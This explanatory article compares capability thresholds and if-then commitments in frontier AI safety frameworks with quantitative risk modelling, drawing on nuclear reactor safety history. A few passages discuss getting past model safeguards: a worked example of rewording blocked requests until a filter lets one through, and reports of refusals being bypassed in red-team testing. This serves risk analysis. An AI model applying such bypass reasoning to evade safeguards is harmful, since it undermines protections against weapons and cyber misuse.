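# Capability thresholds and quantitative risk modelling in frontier AI risk management

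## How AI companies decide whether a model is safe enough

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capabilities of its time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of what these models can do is useful, but some of it could also help a person cause large-scale harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Before a company develops a model further or releases it, the company has to judge whether the model is safe enough.

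Many AI companies have published a safety framework, which is a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks contain if-then commitments, which say that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place or delay the work. The level of capability at which a commitment takes effect is called a capability threshold. Companies run tests called capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached it. Critics object that these tests leave out how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and they want companies to estimate both in numbers.

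### The decisions at stake

The company first decides during training whether to continue or stop. Even an unreleased model may be dangerous, because a thief could copy its weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model with enough computing power. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The comparison includes OpenAI's framework, which addresses this risk through two threshold levels. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

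A company's staff usually work with a new model before the public does, and they may connect it to code and computers that customers cannot reach. Practice for deciding whether this internal use is safe is less settled than for public release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after.

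A company can give a model to a few trusted customers, offer it to everyone through an API (a connection that lets outside software send requests to a model on the company's own computers), or publish its weights. With open weights, outsiders can copy the model, train it further, remove its safety features and build it into automated tools, and the company cannot recall the copies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the difference between these forms of release as a multiplier on expected harm, set at 1 for public API access. It is below 1 for restricted access and can be above 1 for open weights. The multiplier is a simplifying assumption, but it shows why the same model may be acceptable under one form of release and unacceptable under another.

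In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers and wrote working programs to exploit them. The Future of Life Institute cites Mythos as an example of capabilities that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. In June, Anthropic publicly released a successor, Fable 5, with safeguards.

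### Hazard, harm and risk

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes a hazard from a risk using the example of an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard, a source of possible harm such as the deaths of people on board. Risk also includes the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm. The risk of crossing is great in a rowboat but small on the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the liner is a safeguard.

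Kaplan and Garrick express risk as hazard ÷ safeguards. The equation illustrates an idea and is of little use for calculation. More safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes, but never zero. A liner with a sound hull, a trained crew and enough lifeboats may still sink, and that remaining possibility is the residual risk. Awareness also counts as a safeguard, because a captain who knows where the ice is runs less risk than one who does not.

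For a definition precise enough to use with numbers, Kaplan and Garrick started from three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole list of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Suppose two people set out in a rowboat, with a 1 in 10 chance that it sinks and both drown, and 2,000 people board a liner, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that it sinks and everyone dies. Multiplying probability by consequence gives 0.2 expected deaths for each boat (0.1 × 2 and 0.0001 × 2,000). But a person in the rowboat is a thousand times more likely to die, and only the liner's sinking could kill thousands at once. This is why Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as "probability and consequence" rather than probability times consequence.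 The product, known as expected harm, is still convenient when an analyst needs one figure to compare, and Anterola and colleagues use it for AI.

The list of scenarios cannot be complete, because nobody can think of every scenario. Kaplan and Garrick answered a critic of nuclear safety studies on this point by adding a line for everything else. The analyst then has to assign that line a probability and give evidence for it. This is a modest remedy, since the estimate can be badly wrong, but it stops the analyst from treating unforeseen scenarios as impossible.

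They also distinguished between two things that people call probability. A frequency comes from repeated trials, such as the share of sinkings in records of many thousands of liner crossings. A probability, in their usage, is a number that expresses how confident someone is, given what that person knows. The first voyage of a new type of vessel has no such records, so only the second kind is available. Most severe harms from frontier models are closer to this case, because there is little or no record of past trials to count.

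The same terms apply to AI. A model's ability to find unknown flaws in software is a hazard. In one risk scenario, a criminal gang uses the model to break into a hospital's network, locks the files and demands a ransom. The likelihood depends on how many gangs try, how often, and how many of the attempts succeed. The harm is the money lost and the injury to patients whose treatment stops. Safeguards include training the model to refuse such requests, monitoring accounts for misuse, restricting who gets access and protecting the weights from theft. The risk that remains after all of these is the residual risk, which is the quantity that matters for a release.

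*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, in defining risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper distinguishes risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how serious the harm is, from risk evaluation, which is the judgement whether that much risk is acceptable. Risk analysis need not produce figures. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Paté-Cornell (2025) contrasts qualitative assessments, whose results are adjectives such as "small", with quantitative ones, which compute the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios.

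### Limits on compute, capability and risk

Suppose a harbourmaster must decide which vessels may leave port. He could limit the length of the voyage, which he can read off a chart, because longer voyages tend to meet worse weather. He could require a closed deck and lifeboats on any vessel leaving when the waves are above four metres. Or he could refuse any crossing with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the ship, but for that he would need to know about the vessel, the crew and the route as well as the waves.

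AI companies and governments have the same choice of what to measure:

- A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation that goes into training a model. It measures an input, and bears on harm only through the tendency of larger training runs to produce more capable models.
- A capability threshold concerns what the model can do. It measures the hazard, but not who would exploit it, how often or with what success.
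- A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. It refers to harm directly.

Governments have mostly used compute to pick out models for closer attention. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gives the European Union's AI Act and a former US executive order as examples. Compute is easy to apply as a measure, but it can miss small models with dangerous capabilities and flag large models that have none. For this reason, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using compute as an initial filter at most.

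Capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold in company frameworks, and they are usually described in words. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers a model that gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The main precedent for risk thresholds comes from outside AI. The Frontier Model Forum points to aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour and have long records of how aircraft fail.

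The wording of a threshold can fit two of these categories. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber attacks applies when a model gives enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the increase in the number of attackers, their attempts, their success or the damage they cause, compared with what they would manage without AI. The threshold refers to harm but gives no figure for it. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber refers only to what the model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well defended target. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

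### How safety frameworks arose

METR put forward the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024. These policies were voluntary.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have joined since. Each signatory promised to publish a framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". According to Raman and colleagues, 27 nations and the European Union announced at the same summit that they also intended to define such thresholds. The commitments allow a company to define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors, as long as it is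 possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories of the Seoul commitments had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and told Mistral to publish a full one.

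Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They differ in how they define their thresholds, how often the company runs its evaluations, and how much margin it leaves between a test result and the threshold. They also change often. METR's *Published company policies*, in a copy from November 2026, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, including five released since February 2026, beginning with version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the legal duties that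 the European Union and California now attach to them, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

### The parties to the dispute

Most of the large developers rely on capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum defends as a workable compromise. Holden Karnofsky argued for if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. Other researchers, many of them connected with the French nonprofit SaferAI, want companies to estimate risk in numbers. Stelling and colleagues, working there, ask each company to state the maximum risk it will accept as a probability and a severity of harm. Malcolm Murray, also of SaferAI, and his co-authors published a six-step method for estimating risk in December 2025. A third group would combine thresholds with risk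 estimates. Leonie Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that risk estimates should help set capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues apply that proposal to cyber attacks. They calculate expected harm to inform the threshold, but leave the decision to release out of the calculation.

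## The case for if-then capability thresholds

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 on the first versions of if-then commitments and privately encouraged companies to adopt them. He made the public case for them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He argued that people could agree on what to do about a dangerous capability without first agreeing on whether or when it would appear, and he did not claim to know how likely an AI-assisted catastrophe was.

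### Why commit in advance

Some people expect a model that can talk a novice through making a biological weapon to appear very soon, while others think one won't appear for a very long time, if ever. Sceptics will oppose a rule that requires costly safeguards on every model now. They have much less reason to oppose a rule that requires them only if such a model appears, because they expect to pay for little more than the tests. People who expect the danger soon can support the same rule, because they expect it to bring safeguards soon.

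Suppose safeguards would cost a company $100 million, and one director thinks there is an 80% chance that the next model will need them, while another thinks the chance is 2%. If the company must install the safeguards regardless, both directors expect it to pay $100 million. Under an if-then rule, which requires the safeguards only if tests show the model needs them, the first director expects it to pay $80 million and the second $2 million, plus the cost of testing. Both can vote for the rule without agreeing on the odds.

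They do have to agree that the capability would be dangerous enough to justify a $100 million cost if it appeared. Karnofsky accepts that whether any commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk, and in his main example he assumes that the benefits exceed the costs. An if-then rule therefore removes the dispute about when the capability will appear, but not the one about how dangerous it would be.

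The rule also lets a company release a model as before if the model lacks the capability, which matters to governments that want safety without slowing the whole industry.

Committing early gives companies time to prepare safeguards. In 2024 nobody knew how to make a language model reliably refuse dangerous requests without making it refuse nearly everything. Protecting weights from theft takes many practices, and one weak practice can undo the rest. A company that has promised to have both safeguards ready has a reason to forecast when it will need them and to hire accordingly. Anthropic reported that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting its standard in time. Karnofsky hoped that companies would start to compete on safeguards, since the company with the best ones could release powerful models first.

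The remaining argument is that capabilities are easier to measure than risks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI developers lack the long records that aviation regulators rely on, may face new kinds of failure, and cannot easily model how people will use a general-purpose system. Testers can already measure capabilities by giving a model a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. The Forum expects risk thresholds to offer a more direct basis for decisions "if and when robust estimation methods are available". This argument for capability thresholds will therefore weaken if risk estimates improve.

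Defenders also doubt that companies should wait for better estimates. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that companies do not wait for a thorough cost-benefit analysis before they build larger systems, so they should not wait for one before they commit to safeguards. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) recommended that they develop risk management the way software companies develop products, by releasing an early version and continuing to improve it.

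### Choosing the threshold

Karnofsky calls a capability threshold a "tripwire". He wants each one to start from a plausible threat beyond the dangers society already faces. The safeguards against it should be difficult or slow to build, because a company can adopt cheap and quick ones immediately without any rule. The capability should also be one that might emerge relatively soon, and it should be described clearly enough to guide the design of a demanding test.

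His strictest condition concerns damage. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The damage has to remain high after society reacts. A model that is very good at fraud might not meet this condition, because banks would respond to the first incidents by spending more on detection, perhaps using similar models.

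He proposed six thresholds as a starting point:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
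- automating or dramatically accelerating research on AI itself.

The condition on damage covers both likelihood and severity. Karnofsky writes that, in principle, the reduction in expected damage from the safeguards should outweigh their downsides, including delays to useful applications. He therefore uses a rough risk estimate to choose the threshold, and after that the company only has to test for the capability. These estimates had little support in 2024, when Karnofsky acknowledged that no analysis of these threats had yet reached the stage of an in-depth public report, and that judgement calls about likelihood would always play a large part.

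### From threat to decision

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make a given weapon of this kind, and very few of them want to. An expert might be able to coach a beginner remotely by looking at photographs and video of the work in progress. A model that could do the same would give any terrorist with access to it an expert adviser. The threat also depends on conditions outside AI. For example, strict controls on the sale of made-to-order DNA might stop even a well-advised beginner.

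The capability threshold restates this threat as something a model can do. In the example, a model crosses the threshold if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines that this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

Nobody can test this directly, because volunteers would have to make and release a weapon. The closest substitute is a laboratory study in which volunteers, only some of whom have the model, attempt tasks as hard as the real ones using a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. Researchers can also have a human expert play a future model and answer volunteers' questions over chat. The transcripts show which steps beginners fail at, and researchers can use them to write questions for quicker tests. In the simplest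 tests, which were the most common in 2024, researchers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

A model that does badly on a simple question test is unlikely to be able to coach a novice in making a weapon, but one that does well may still be far from able to, because coaching is much harder than answering questions. Once models pass the simple tests, companies need harder ones, and Karnofsky wants them to describe the hardest in advance. He calls this a "limit eval" and gives the example of a model guiding an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could then show it to be safe, and he thinks the company should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability.

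A low score on a capability test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, with better tools, or after further training. Drawing out a model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation, takes skill and time. Testers can also overestimate a model's ability if it memorised similar questions during training. Test designers try to prevent this by keeping their questions off the public web.

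Even careful testers may miss something, so the company leaves a safety margin. It acts when the results suggest that a model is fairly close to the threshold, rather than waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

Under Karnofsky's rule, the company may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A red team (people who play the part of attackers) tests the release safeguards by trying to get round them, and approves them only if it fails. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have drawn on guidelines from RAND, a research institute, on the security needed to protect weights from different kinds of thief.

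A company that cannot provide both safeguards must not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky writes that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

### Flagging a capability and permitting a release

A company may still be able to release a model with a dangerous capability if its safeguards are good enough to contain it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) therefore separates two kinds of threshold. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. An "acceptable development or deployment threshold" is the standard that the model and its safeguards must meet before the company trains it further or releases it. When a model reaches the first threshold, the company checks whether the model and its safeguards meet the second.

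The deployment threshold concerns residual risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers judge this risk from the model's capabilities, the expected effectiveness of its safeguards and society's resilience. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. Companies that rely on capability thresholds therefore still assess risk before a release, but without numbers.

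Companies also have to choose a baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a certain year, holds every model to the same standard, but a careful company may fall behind if its rivals release similar models with weaker safeguards. With a moving baseline, a company considers only what its model adds to the tools and models already available. This can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls "risk creep". If each new model may raise the risk by up to 5% above the level left by earlier models, the risk could be 63% higher after ten models (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no single release looked serious. The Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

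### OpenAI's rule for biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's rule for these weapons includes every step in the sequence. The wording here comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the 2025 thresholds to classify the company's new model, Astra.

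The threat is more frequent chemical or biological terrorism by groups other than states, using agents that are already known. OpenAI tracks a threat of this kind only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible path from the capability to the harm
- tests can closely track the potential for harm
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
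- nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it "can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

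Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers, having decided in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. These tests check whether the model can supply sensitive information at five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

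To find the model's full ability, testers use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI planned to publish the weights, testers would also train the model further, because outsiders could do the same.

OpenAI builds in a margin by treating each result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model might do in the world. It also starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. It did so for cyber capability in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the higher, "Critical" level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its work because of that assessment. It confirmed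 the finding more than three weeks after the announcement.

For a model at the High level, OpenAI requires strong protection of the weights and, before release, strong safeguards against misuse. Staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each with a safeguard, and decide how to measure whether the safeguard works and what result would be good enough. They may argue that users cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy customers will have access. Their report must assess the residual risk.

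The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, first reviews the test results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs more study. It then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". If they do, it recommends release; otherwise, it can ask for more evidence, stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must now also pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to the public. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

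The procedure specifies who reports to whom and when, but the outcome depends on the committee's judgement in applying two much less specific terms, "meaningful" and "sufficiently".

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels in each risk category. High covers capabilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical covers those that create a new kind of danger. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is at the Critical level if it can help an expert "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once it has the right equipment. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in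 May 2026 to address laws in California and the European Union, has its own risk tiers and also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the *Preparedness Framework* was still "the foundation" of its approach.

Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels for each kind of danger. The biological level in its 2024 framework resembled OpenAI's High level, since it covered models that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. That framework did not specify which safeguards went with which level, and the company chose them case by case. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that Google had added "tracked tiers" below its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like OpenAI's High level, a lower tier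 lets a company respond before a model reaches the most dangerous level.

The two companies also differ in how far their promises depend on competitors. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google's adoption of the protocols in its 2025 framework could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must first find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

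### What the defenders concede

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary rules to hold against strong commercial pressure. He suggested that early commitments include an escape clause letting a company drop its promise if a less careful rival was close to building more capable models. In the long run he wanted regulation, qualified external auditors and probably international agreement. Companies have since loosened some of their promises, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

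If-then rules suit sudden catastrophes that a company can prevent. They are a poor fit for harm that builds up through many small incidents, for which Karnofsky thought it might be better to watch for problems and react. The rules may also focus on the wrong dangers, since the worst risk may be one that nobody has thought of. Karnofsky replied to this objection that different threats often call for the same safeguards. For instance, strong protection against the theft of model weights would help whatever a thief meant to do with them.

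No test can fully rule out a dangerous capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of a model after training. Karnofsky granted that the if-then approach could not be cautious enough for people who think the danger is both huge and imminent.

### A proxy that outsiders can check

Critics' main objection to capability thresholds is that capability is only a proxy for risk. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that it is an "indirect proxy". The defenders' best reply is that outsiders can check this proxy.

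Outsiders can check a capability result more easily than an estimate of risk. If a company reports that its model correctly answers 30% of a set of questions on laboratory work, a government institute with access to the model can run the same test and check the score. If the company reports that the model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands, the institute can criticise the reasoning but can't test the figure by experiment. Waiting a year would hardly help, because even if the true figure were 1 in 100, there would still be a 99% chance that the model led to no such attack that year.

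Outside testing matters because a company that judges its own model has a commercial interest in the answer. Outside testers can challenge the company's claims about capability with their own results. They can also test safeguards, as the UK AI Safety Institute did in 2024 when it showed how easily users could get past the refusals of models available at the time.

In practice, outsiders can check only as much as the company allows. OpenAI promises independent evaluation only when it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". A thorough check also requires a version of the model that does not refuse requests, which usually only the developer can supply. Published results are a weak substitute for independent checks. Google's safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, runs to 217 pages, yet the blogger thezvi, in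 *Gemini 4 Argon*, often could not tell what the scores meant.

An outsider who confirms a model's score must still judge whether the test measures the danger. Karnofsky's limit evals would help, because experts could agree in advance on the hardest test, then debate openly whether failing an easier test shows that a model would fail the hardest one. No such test exists for the last step of OpenAI's rule, where the company judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

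## The case for putting numbers on risk

In the last step of OpenAI's rule, a committee judges whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. Critics of capability thresholds think the committee cannot do so unless someone first estimates the risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a dangerous capability is a source of risk rather than a risk, so a test score should be only one input to a risk estimate.

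### What a test score leaves out

Suppose a company has a filter that blocks 90% of requests for help with a weapon. If the model would cause 1,000 deaths a year on average without the filter, it might still cause 100 a year with it. If the model would cause one death in ten years, the filter might reduce that to one in a century. The company would presumably refuse to release the model in the first case and might release it in the second, but it can't tell which case it faces from the capability test or the 90% figure.

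The real reduction also depends on how many times attackers try. If a filter blocks 90% of requests and is equally likely to miss each attempt, a person who rewords a request and tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The filter might therefore stop only about a third of people who are this persistent.

A risk model breaks a scenario into steps and puts a number on each, which would let the company estimate the harm with and without the filter. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) want such models to support specific claims, for instance that a certain test score gives 90% confidence that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. A company or regulator could compare that figure with the limit it had set.

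Capability tests also leave out the attackers, their targets and their route to harm. If a model doubles the share of criminal gangs' attacks that succeed and the number of gangs stays the same, the harm doubles. If the model also makes the crime so easy that five times as many gangs take it up, the harm rises tenfold, even though the test result is the same. OpenAI's and Karnofsky's thresholds for biological weapons describe the attacker, but neither includes an estimate of how many such people would try.

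Critics also object to vague words such as "meaningful". Suppose a model raises novices' success at a laboratory task from 10% to 15%. A committee might call that increase meaningful in a quiet month but not in the week a rival launches a product, and neither decision would break its own rule. Murray and colleagues add that a forecast of "significantly" more harm is hard to prove wrong, whereas a company that forecasts ten times the damage has reason to re-examine its risk model if the damage stays flat.

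If a company put numbers on risk, a reviewer with the old and new estimates could see which figure had changed and ask why. The company could still fool itself, since it can lower an estimate as easily as it can reinterpret a word.

### Two capabilities below their thresholds

A capability that causes little concern alone may become dangerous in combination with another. Suppose a gang that wants to hold a business to ransom must trick an employee into giving up a password, then get from that employee's computer to the servers that hold the company's files. Without AI, an inexperienced gang succeeds at each step 5% of the time. An AI developer sets the threshold for each capability at a 50% success rate, and its new model raises such gangs' success rate to 40% at each step.

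| Steps the model helps with | Gets the password | Then reaches the servers | Successful attacks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Password only | 40% | 5% | 20 |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 160 |

The model crosses neither threshold, so the developer's rule requires no new safeguards, but successful attacks become 64 times as common. A developer who considered only one of the capabilities would have expected them to become eight times as common.

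Defenders of thresholds can answer that this developer chose the wrong tests. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber covers the automation of a whole attack, and Karnofsky's limit eval has an amateur complete a whole task. Such tests can detect combinations if the testers thought of them. But in the example, a test of the whole attack would give a score of 16%, and the developer would still have to decide whether that was too high, which depends on how many gangs there are, how often they attack and how much damage they do.

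Breaking the attack into steps also helps the developer choose safeguards. Cutting the success rate of either step back to 5% would reduce successful attacks from 160 to 20, so the developer could start with whichever step was cheaper to protect. If the experts agreed about one step but gave estimates from 10% to 70% for the other, the developer would know to study the disputed step next.

Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, and that an estimate is only as good as its assumptions. They do not claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones.

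### Reactor safety before 1975

Advocates of quantitative risk modelling cite nuclear power as their main precedent. In their account, engineers used to argue that reactors were safe by pointing to physical barriers, until a 1975 study estimated the probabilities of accidents. Critics attacked the study, but the advocates say the accident at Three Mile Island then showed its value. This account is mostly accurate, but it simplifies the history.

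Early reactor designers listed the accidents they considered credible, such as a loss of outside power, and added safety features for each. They left out events such as a meteor strike, which they thought possible but not credible. They expected the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radiation if everything else failed.

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a 1953 attempt by General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, to calculate the chance of a disaster. The company's head of statistics there proposed to estimate the chance of each small malfunction in a chain and combine the estimates. Eight months later General Electric concluded that it could not get a realistic answer. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and its statisticians and reactor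 engineers did not know each other's fields.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the NRC's historian, reports that later attempts went no better. A 1957 study for Congress found that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million for each year a reactor ran, but admitted that nobody knew the real figure.

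When the AEC updated the study in the mid-1960s, one firm estimated that a major accident could happen as often as once in 500 reactor-years. A second estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. Even the highest figure in that range was 200,000 times lower than the first firm's. The AEC published neither estimate and presented its reliance on barriers and cautious design as a strength.

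The argument from barriers failed in 1966, when experts reviewing two large new reactors realised that a melting core might break through the containment building. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero". Afterwards the industry had to argue that a severe accident was possible but extremely unlikely. The AEC relied more on backup systems, and its staff adopted an informal goal of no more than one major accident in a million reactor-years. Nobody could verify that a reactor met this goal, and it was several years before anyone could calculate such probabilities credibly.

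### WASH-1400 and its critics

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the WASH-1400 study. Stephen Hanauer, one of the AEC's technical advisers, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" His superiors had political reasons to go ahead, as they wanted to bury the alarming casualty figures from earlier studies and persuade the public that reactors were safe. Wellock reports that they gave full approval in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate of one in a million, based more on judgement than on method.

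Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and traces it back to the parts that could cause it. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the power supply accounts for about 10 of those 11 failures.

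The 1974 draft surprised its sponsors. It put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly 60 times Rasmussen's rough estimate of one in a million. With 100 reactors, that means a meltdown about every 170 years rather than every 10,000. The team also found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events, such as small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks and other dramatic failures.

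The NRC, which replaced the AEC as regulator in 1975, praised the final report and announced that the risk from reactors was very low compared with other risks. Critics objected, and a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study. The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed the study had greatly understated its margins of error. They also found that the executive summary gave too favourable an impression of reactor risks, and that Rasmussen's staff had evaded some valid criticism.

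In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the study's numbers to compare designs if they took account of the criticisms, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. They also could not estimate absolute probabilities of failure without adequate data.

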